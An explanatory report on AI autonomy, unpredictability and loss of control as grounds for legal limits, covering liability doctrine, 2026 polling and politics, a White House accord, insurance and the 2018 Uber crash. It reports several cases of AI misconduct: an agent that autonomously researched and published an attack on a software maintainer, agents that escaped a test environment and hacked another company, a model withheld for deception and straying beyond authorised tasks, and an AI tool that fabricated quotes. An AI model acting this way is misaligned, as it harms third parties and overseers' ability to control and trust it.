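# Autonomy, Unpredictability and Loss of Control as Reasons for Legal and Social Limits on AI

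## What autonomy, unpredictability and control mean in law

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly carry out tasks without a person approving each step. Legislators, judges and campaigners who want to restrict such systems tend to give three reasons: the systems act on their own, their makers cannot predict what the systems will do, and people may be unable to stop them in time. These reasons bear on different parts of the law, though they often appear together as if they were one. A rule that deals with one can leave the others unaddressed.

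In February 2026 an AI agent harmed Scott Shambaugh by publishing a 1,100-word blog post attacking him, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody had ordered it to. (An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, code or accounts.) Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used software library for drawing charts, had rejected code that the agent submitted, and the agent then researched him and wrote the post. The agent ran under the name MJ Rathbun on open-source software called OpenClaw. Shambaugh's reconstruction, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), places the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that continued day and night.

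The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to a follow-up post by Shambaugh, reprinted on the AI Incident Database's page for *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to answer comments without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. Nobody can verify this. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

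### Three properties that can come apart

A system is autonomous if it can choose and carry out actions without a human directing each step. It is unpredictable if its makers and users cannot say beforehand what it will do in a given situation. It is controllable if an identified person can limit, correct or stop it in time, and loss of control occurs when the people responsible for it can no longer do so.

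Autonomy, unpredictability and loss of control do not always occur together. A thermostat switches the heating on and off unattended, but its owner knows at what temperature it will do so and can turn it off. A chess program may surprise its programmers with its moves, but it can only play chess. Control can also fail without autonomy. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes a Mars vehicle that a technician steers by radio from Earth. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so in a sandstorm the technician cannot stop the vehicle before it falls into a hole.

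Autonomy also varies in degree and kind. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, contrasts cruise control, which is only automated because the driver supervises it and stays in charge, with a vehicle that makes decisions without input from a driver. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, draw a finer distinction for AI agents. The user keeps "goal autonomy" and sets the aim, while the agent has "solution autonomy" and chooses the means, which can include recruiting other AI systems or making payments. Most surprises come from the agent's choice of means. The Rathbun agent had an innocuous goal, and so, presumably, did the OpenAI agent that hacked another company's platform in July 2026.

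Chesterman separates three concerns about autonomy: the practical difficulty of managing risk, the morality of letting machines make certain decisions at all, and the legitimacy of public authorities handing their powers to algorithms. Making AI systems easier to predict and control helps only with the first. Someone who believes that no machine should ever decide to kill a person will still object even if the machine is reliable.

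### Foreseeability, causation and two kinds of lost control

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, traced how autonomy complicates foreseeability and causation, two concepts on which liability rests. Foreseeability is the legal test of whether a reasonable person should have expected harm of a given kind, even if not the exact event. Causation is the link between someone's conduct and the harm. His best example is C-Path, a machine-learning program for cancer prognosis. Pathologists suspected that studying the stroma, the supportive tissue around a tumour, alongside the tumour cells might help them judge a patient's outlook. C-Path found that in breast cancer the stroma was a better guide than the cancer cells, which contradicted both common sense and prevailing medical thought.

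Scherer attributed C-Path's unexpected finding to the way programs search, not to creativity. People who are short of time settle for a solution that is good enough and pass over options that look odd. A program can search far more possibilities and has no such habits, so it will sometimes reach an answer that nobody expected, not even its designer. C-Path's finding was welcome, and doctors could accept or ignore it. The same capacity can do damage in a system that acts on its results. Developers have little reason to remove it, since the ability to find what humans miss is a large part of what customers pay for.

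Learning complicates causation because a system that learns in use behaves partly according to what it encounters after it leaves its designer. Scherer worried that a court might treat this experience as a superseding cause, an intervening event significant enough to free the original wrongdoer from liability, and that the victim might then have nobody to sue. The Rathbun agent illustrates the problem. A text file described the agent's character and included the line "Don't stand down". The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when that line was added. Scherer thought courts could adjust the rules of causation for systems that learn, as they have for earlier technologies.

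Scherer distinguished between losses of local and general control. Local control is lost when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, and general control is lost when no human can. Malfunctions, security breaches, flawed programming and speed can all cause a loss of control. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs interacted so quickly that they did great economic damage in a very short time, although trades are reversible in theory. A loss of general control would be far more dangerous, but Scherer noted that even this need not do much harm if the system's objectives matched the public's, which he doubted anyone could guarantee. He quoted a textbook example in which a system's objective is to minimise human suffering and the best solution is to end the human race.

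By this standard, the Rathbun incident involved no loss of control. The operator could have switched the agent off but left it running for six days after the attack. That was a failure to use control, and the law has long had rules for such failures.

### Four grounds of liability

Courts have four established ways of making someone pay when a machine causes harm, but lawyers disagree about whether these are enough for AI. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) examines the argument that AI is essentially like other technologies introduced since the First Industrial Revolution and needs no special legal treatment.

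**Negligence** is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. A plaintiff in the United States has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused an injury, and that the two were closely enough connected, which lawyers call proximate cause. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that foreseeability matters to duty, breach and proximate cause, but that the level of detail at which it is tested changes. For breach, most courts look at the risk that the conduct created, so a drunk driver who hits a mailbox is as negligent as one who kills two teenagers. For proximate cause, juries look at the particular injury, and a claim can fail because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. An AI developer will therefore want to describe the accident in as much detail as possible, because a more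 specific chain of events is harder to foresee.

**Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), an early landmark, Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a car maker could owe a duty of care to anyone a badly made car would foreseeably injure, not only to the immediate buyer. Courts today look for a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or a missing warning. In learning systems, a defect is hard to define. Matthias points out that reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, cannot work without errors, so a mistake may be a sign that the machine is operating as designed.

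**Strict liability** is liability without proof of carelessness. A company that blasts rock near houses pays for broken walls even if it took every precaution. The victim still has to show that the activity caused the harm, but not what the company should have done differently, which is often the hardest thing to show with an opaque AI system. The drawback is that careful developers pay along with careless ones, and some may keep useful products off the market.

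**An employer's liability for employees** also requires no fault on the employer's part, though it does require fault in the employee. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a "harbormaster" employed by the Grace Line failed to check the mooring lines of some barges in New York harbour properly. The barges broke loose and one of them sank. The company argued that he had no authority to judge moorings, but he had testified that this was part of his job, and the appeals court held the company liable. Reed and colleagues resist comparing an AI agent to an employee, because it does not reason as a human does. It may mistake correlation for cause, its tolerance for risk may differ from its user's without anyone noticing, and it cannot reliably explain why it acted. A machine is also not a legal person and so cannot itself be negligent, which means the employer would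 not be liable under this rule unless courts extended it by analogy.

### The Hand formula when nobody knows the probability

*Carroll Towing* is famous for another reason. The barge that sank, the *Anna C*, had no attendant on board; he had left 21 hours before the accident. Had he been there, he would have noticed the leak, and nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat. To decide whether the barge's owner had been careless, Judge Learned Hand named three variables: the probability of the accident (P), the gravity of the injury if it happens (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if

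B < P × L

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent. In a crowded wartime harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges about, Hand thought it fair to require an attendant during the working hours of daylight. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Suppose an AI company could have prevented an accident with a safeguard costing $2 million, and the accident did $100 million of damage. Under the formula, the company was negligent if the probability of the accident, P, was above 2%, because the expected loss would then exceed the cost of the safeguard. Drifting barges were familiar in New York harbour, but for a new kind of AI agent there may be no record from which to estimate P. If competent experts put it on either side of 2%, the formula cannot settle whether the company was negligent.

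A court could average the estimates. If it gives 1% and 5% equal weight, the average is 3% and the company loses. The company wins only if the lower figure gets more than three quarters of the weight. But the parties would then dispute the weights, and there is no record to settle those either. The case is easier to decide when the possible loss is very large. With $10 billion at stake, the threshold falls to 0.02%, or one in 5,000, and a developer would struggle to show that the risk of a poorly understood system was lower than that.

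Testing is a better option. Abungu notes that courts judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time. If a $200,000 trial would have shown whether the risk was above or below 2%, a court may well treat skipping it as careless in itself, and the company cannot improve its position by not testing.

The choice between strict liability and negligence is largely a choice about who should bear the loss when the probability of an accident is unknown. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to know that probability. The company pays $100 million if the accident happens, however much it spent on safety, so it has to make its own estimate and bears the loss if the estimate is wrong. Under negligence, the victim has to prove that the company was careless, which is usually harder when the probability is unknown.

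### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts from a simpler idea than Hand's, that it is unjust to blame people for what they could not control. When an ordinary machine does what its operating manual describes, the operator is responsible for the consequences. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias argues from three premises that this arrangement does not work for learning machines.

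1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use changes the rules by which it acts, so its maker can neither predict nor prevent what it will do in a particular case.
3. Often the operator cannot supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.

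Machines will therefore do some harm for which no human can justly be held responsible, a problem called the responsibility gap. Matthias expects the gap to widen because society will not give up such machines, since no simpler ones can do the work. One of his cases is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and the company loses a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have known what the elevator would do at that moment.

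The argument depends heavily on the words "in a particular case" in the second premise. Matthias considers that a manufacturer might know that 97% of its elevators run within 1% of their best performance, but sets this figure aside on the ground that a statistic is no guarantee against an individual error. Negligence law has never required such a guarantee. Hand's P is itself a statistic, and a court that knows how often elevators strand people can decide whether the maker should have fitted an override, even though nobody predicted the incident on the 34th floor. The gap in law is therefore narrower than the gap in blame that Matthias describes, and arises where even the statistic is missing.

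A more direct reply is that someone chose to release the machine knowing it would be unpredictable, and that person can answer for the choice. Abungu argues that opacity and unpredictability result from "abstraction choices", design decisions in which developers give up interpretability and direct control in exchange for performance. He thinks it would be unfair to let developers escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that they engineered. He wants courts to accept as a general rule, at the duty stage, that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (the pursuit of aims that the makers did not intend). Juries would still examine the facts of each case when deciding breach and proximate cause, so developers would not be liable for freakish accidents. His proposal covers personal injury under US negligence law, so it offers little to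 someone in Shambaugh's position, whose complaint was about his reputation.

Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote. He concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual concealed their dangers, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. I think the abstraction argument is weakest here.

If a developer could have built an equally capable but more predictable system, it chose the risk. If nobody could have, the developer chose only whether to release the system, and it has to defend the release by weighing the benefits against the dangers, which again depends on the unknown P. Reed and colleagues add that people who work through agents or tools are legally liable only for foreseeable failures against which they took too few precautions. The reply therefore gives the victim someone to sue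 but leaves open how much of the harm that defendant has to pay for.

It also leaves open which of several companies should be the defendant. Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, argue that accountability makes sense only where the responsible party has knowledge and the ability to control at the same time, and Reed and colleagues apply the point to the AI supply chain. The developer who trains a model knows its weaknesses but not how people will use it. The deployer who adapts it for a purpose often has less technical skill. The user knows the setting and the stakes but may know nothing about the model's weaknesses. Rathbun's operator added to the problem by switching between models from several providers, so no single company knew everything the agent was doing.

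Reed and colleagues would still hold the user responsible first, but would also let regulators act against developers and deployers, according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* instead proposes tying liability to the reason for the failure, which would require developers to track the provenance of their workflows.

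In the Rathbun case, someone was plausibly at fault but nobody knew who, a further gap that has little to do with learning machines. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, define accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain their conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. In some arrangements, they argue, no actor can fill that role, and no effort will help until the arrangement changes. They applied 20 diagnostic questions to OpenClaw and found 17 of the conditions they were looking for, including that the agent was the only identifiable actor. They based this count on their own reading of three public sources. But lawmakers can at least address anonymity, and Shambaugh asks for rules that would let people trace an agent to its operator.

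### Before harm, after harm, and outside the law

Licences, certification, safety standards and bans act before harm occurs. Damages, fines and criminal penalties act afterwards, although the prospect of them also influences what people do beforehand. A court that acts afterwards has the advantage of knowing what happened, but victims have to bear the cost and stress of suing. Fraser complains about this burden in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, but still urges lawyers to use existing laws until better regulation arrives.

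Damages also deter only those who can pay them. Economists call a defendant without enough money "judgment-proof", and *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) applies the idea to AI, using a model by the economist Steven Shavell. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. A company whose assets y are smaller than h can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y and spends too little. In the earlier example, with P at 5%, a company worth $10 million faces an expected loss of $500,000 without the $2 million safeguard, so it will leave the safeguard out, although a court would call this negligent. Only a company with more than $40 million to lose has a financial reason to pay for it. The article concludes that controlling hazardous AI depends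 on efficient safety regulation before accidents happen, and rejects a separate legal personality for AI systems.

Regulating AI before it causes harm is also difficult. Scherer observed that people can develop AI with little visible infrastructure, working from many places at once and using parts that others designed for other purposes. Outsiders may also be unable to see how the result works, he noted. But he expected large companies, which regulators can find easily, to lead the field.

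Scherer's own proposal combines the two approaches. A new agency would test AI systems and certify the safe ones, considering factors such as the risk of physical harm and the mechanisms for human control. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would face strict liability, and a victim could recover the full sum from any company in the chain of development, sale or operation. A victim harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, and a public fund would pay if the liable companies were insolvent. In Hand's terms, the agency would estimate P before the product reached the market, and companies that avoided the tests would bear the risk of not knowing it. The agency could not ban systems, but Scherer conceded that if AI truly posed a catastrophic risk, prior approval like that required for new drugs might be necessary.

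Social tools restrain people without a court or a regulator. Insurers can charge a reckless operator more or refuse cover. Professional bodies can set standards of testing and expel members who ignore them. Customers, colleagues and the press can penalize bad conduct. These tools overlap with law. Chesterman counts taxes and the accreditation of professional bodies as regulation when a public authority backs them, and Scherer lists compulsory insurance as one alternative. But insurers need an estimate of P as much as judges do. Cover may also make customers less careful when insurers cannot observe how careful they are.

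Public pressure works only on someone with a reputation to lose. While reporting on the Rathbun affair, the news site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Readers protested in more than 1,300 comments, the site admitted the error and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh thinks the system worked as it should. Similar pressure could not work on the agent, because anyone can copy, edit or delete it and its operator was anonymous.

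In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Unpredictable systems make the early stage harder because their harms stay hidden for longer. Matthias was already describing the late stage in 2004 when he remarked, about elevators and Mars vehicles, that society cannot do without learning machines. A general loss of control in Scherer's sense would make late correction impossible. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can still correct after they discover their mistakes. For AI, this means settling who can stop a system, and how, before releasing it.

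## Public concern about losing control of AI, and restraints without a law

In September 2026, about eight in ten US adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Congress has not passed a law to do this, but AI companies have made promises to the president and voluntarily held back a model, and some insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risks.

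### What pollsters asked

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC ran that poll on 24–28 September. Its best-known result is that 64% of adults think AI is developing "too fast", while 27% think the pace is "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that more Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) chose "too fast". People can want AI to slow down for many reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then mentioned the film *Terminator*.

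*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys from March to October 2026, with samples of 1,320 to 3,488 adults, to see how much such results depend on wording. It includes only surveys that choose people at random, because anyone can sign up to an opt-in online panel. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question.

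The share of positive answers depends a good deal on wording. Pew lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37% do. Another 52% are more concerned than excited, and 9% are more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34% said more good. Negative answers still outnumber positive ones in all five surveys.

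This gloom may be limited to some Western countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Gallup found that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful, a similar pattern that it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

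In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,202 adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The survey ran on 24–27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which gives the widely quoted total of 73%.

That total doesn't show how likely people think extinction is, since someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen. The shares are smaller when polls ask about likelihood. In an online poll of 2,064 adults by the research firm Public First on 13–15 September, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). In a poll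 of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

Jain's title refers to a second question in the same poll. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% expected extinction but did not name AI. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly 7% of those who expect extinction. Between 5% and 6% of all other voters named AI. So voters who expect AI to end humanity are barely more likely than others to treat it as a political priority. They may doubt that politicians can help, or they may not mean their answer entirely literally.

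### Loss of control against other fears

Polls show how much people fear losing control of AI only when they compare that fear with another. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about misuse. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so the agreement with Quinnipiac's random sample makes its result more credible.

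Economic worries also seem to come first. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that when voters have to choose, they lean towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control. The AP-NORC poll cannot show which worry comes first because its respondents rated each goal separately, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control. Nor can Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), in which 71% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Pew measured what people expect to happen to work, and people can expect job losses even from AI that does exactly what its owner tells it to do.

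If a person uses AI to defraud or attack others, courts have someone to blame, and existing criminal and negligence law mostly applies. But the fear that a third of Quinnipiac's respondents ranked first raises the problem of the responsibility gap.

Some people object to autonomy itself. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final decision, and 26% would let it assist with parole decisions. Katherine Ognyanova of Rutgers thinks people object to unsupervised decisions that significantly affect human lives. This objection is close to Chesterman's concern about whether it is moral to let machines decide.

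Quinnipiac's respondents were less divided on remedies. Some 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Three quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so they are unlikely to find a company's own assurance sufficient.

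### From concern to votes

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) argue in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI. The main evidence is an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called AI "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called it a "major" factor. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, according to the same report.

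Accounts differ on what voters were asked about. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, say the question was about data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says it was about "AI and data centers". In either case, a voter worried about the local water supply and a voter worried about human extinction could have given the same answer. Nazzaro and Frazin add that voters were more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

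An August survey, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), gives a better idea of why people oppose data centres. In it, 1,000 adults explained their views in their own words. Some 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. Environmental harm came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and higher utility bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers, a category wider than fear of losing control. General views of AI also play some part. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one.

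It is also unclear how many votes the issue moved. The August researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats for Congress, even after allowing for party and ideology, but people may have turned against data centres because Democratic candidates were campaigning against them. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had once promised to make his state the centre of AI development. He later announced a halt to new data centre permits but still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called it a halt "in name only".

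Voters approved 40 of 41 measures against data centres, including a construction ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. Such measures can make computing power scarcer or more expensive, but they do not enable anyone to stop an agent that is already running, and a company can build in another state.

Lau and colleagues describe a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. Two Democrats and a Republican co-chair the caucus, which has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills and investigate AI malfunctions. President Trump has resisted rules that might slow the industry, and he can veto any bill Congress passes.

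### A promise to the president

Trump's preferred restraint is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that he and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Each company is to set up four layers of control, described in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

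1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they are aligned, and are meant to keep them from hacking into other systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports from both kinds of reviewer.

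The design is sensible but limited. Someone other than the engineers checks their work, and unfavorable reports reach people who can overrule the chief executive. The outside auditor addresses the objection that companies would be assessing themselves. But accountability, as Nguyen and colleagues define it, also requires a forum that can impose consequences, and here only the company's board can do so. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. A company that dropped it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

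On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If that is right, the company's internal checks worked but its managers ignored the warnings. An independent board committee might have helped, but only if the warnings had reached it and its members had been willing to delay a product.

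A voluntary scheme also does not bind companies that decline to join. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. There was also disagreement about how much the accord achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The promise may indirectly acquire some legal force. In a negligence case, a court can treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, so a signatory that skipped its outside audit would give the victim's lawyers an argument. They could use the same argument against companies that never signed. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tugs had none, but Hand ruled that a whole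 industry can fall short of reasonable care. A court could likewise decide that the safeguards all six signatories promised were inadequate.

Supporters of the accord can fairly point to its speed. OpenAI acknowledged in July that its agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another company, and by the end of September the leading developers had agreed on a set of controls. Congress was in recess ahead of the elections, and Pointer expected no bill to advance soon. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which they can revise more easily than Congress can amend a statute. That flexibility is useful because the systems change every few months, but it also lets the companies relax a standard that has become expensive.

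Secrecy can add to the problem, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a standard they have not read. An order Trump signed in June led to an earlier framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Officials finished it by August, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it would publish the text.

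### OpenAI holds back a model

The clearest example of a company restraining itself is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the aims its makers intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

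The company's management enforces this restraint. OpenAI had set a standard, its staff tested the model against it, and managers who could have released the model chose not to. They made that decision before any customer could use the model. A regulator could not easily have acted as quickly, because the model was not public and OpenAI's staff had the access and knowledge to test it. The decision also concerned the property that matters most for control, which is whether a model stays within its authorised tasks. Users may not be able to limit a model that strays beyond them.

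It is harder to judge whether OpenAI would do the same under more pressure. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, and it put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and on the day of the White House signing it presented products designed to act more independently. The delay to its models was fairly short. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

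Competition discourages longer delays. Even if two developers would both prefer that neither released a risky model, each does best by releasing while the other waits, because it wins the other's customers, and each fears being the one that waits. According to The Blaze, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said in September that the industry should pace its development, but a company that slows down alone may lose ground to a less careful one. A law that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage at home but not against foreign rivals, and foreign competition is Trump's main argument for not slowing down.

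Withholding a model from release also does not restrict its use inside the company. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July, for example, had escaped from a test. A developer that withholds a model while still running it on its own computers protects its customers, but it protects the rest of the public only if its internal security is good.

### Why insurers struggle to price AI

Insurers have a more direct financial reason for caution than AI companies do, because they pay when something goes wrong. An insurer can raise its price, refuse cover, demand tests before it sells a policy, and change the terms when the policy renews, usually every year. In the 1890s American fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment. It grew into Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on household appliances.

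Some insurers have preferred not to cover AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from policies. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. A company whose policy includes such an exclusion must pay for the excluded harm itself.

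A premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's running costs and a return on the money it keeps in reserve for bad years. The expected loss is hard to estimate when accidents are rare. Suppose an insurer has covered 100 companies for ten years without a serious AI accident. From those 1,000 company-years, it can infer by a standard statistical rule that a company's yearly chance of an accident is probably somewhere between almost zero and 3 in 1,000. If an accident costs $100 million, the expected yearly loss per company could then be anywhere from almost nothing to $300,000. In practice the estimate would be even less certain, because most of those years would involve older models, and an agent that can make payments or write to strangers carries different risks from the chatbot it replaced.

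Correlated accidents are also hard to insure, even if the insurer knows their probability exactly. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of an accident that costs $10 million, the insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100 million in total. If the accidents are independent, there will be more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so a reserve of $200 million is nearly always enough. But if all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, one fault could harm all of them at once. If this has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer owes $10 billion in the year it happens.

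| | Independent accidents | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per policy | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Reserve the insurer needs | $200 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly cost of the reserve per policy, at 8% | $16,000 | $800,000 |
| Premium before running costs | $116,000 | $900,000 |

Few customers would pay nine times the expected loss, so the insurer may as well exclude the risk. Real cases lie between the two columns, since companies use different models and set them up differently. But a few developers supply most of the market, and one faulty update can reach all of a developer's customers on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

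The effect of an exclusion on safety depends on who then bears the risk. A large company that must pay for its own accidents has a strong incentive to prevent them. A judgment-proof company, such as the $10 million company that left out the $2 million safeguard, lacks that incentive. Insurance could correct this. An insurer that covered the whole $100 million loss would have to charge at least $5 million without the safeguard and far less with it, so an insured company would install it. But a company with so little to lose has no financial reason to buy the cover either, so insurance restrains such companies only if a customer or a law requires them to buy it.

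## Self-driving cars and the question of who is the driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Traffic law assumes that every car has a driver who obeys the signs and is responsible for a crash. In this car, software steered and braked while Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. Uber paid her to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

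### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
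|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software holds back braking for one second |
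| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans to slow down gradually |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. The car was 350 feet away when it detected her, and at that speed it needed about 135 feet to stop, even within the limits Uber had set on its braking.

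Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed a one-second delay in which the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it would not brake hard to soften the impact.

Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

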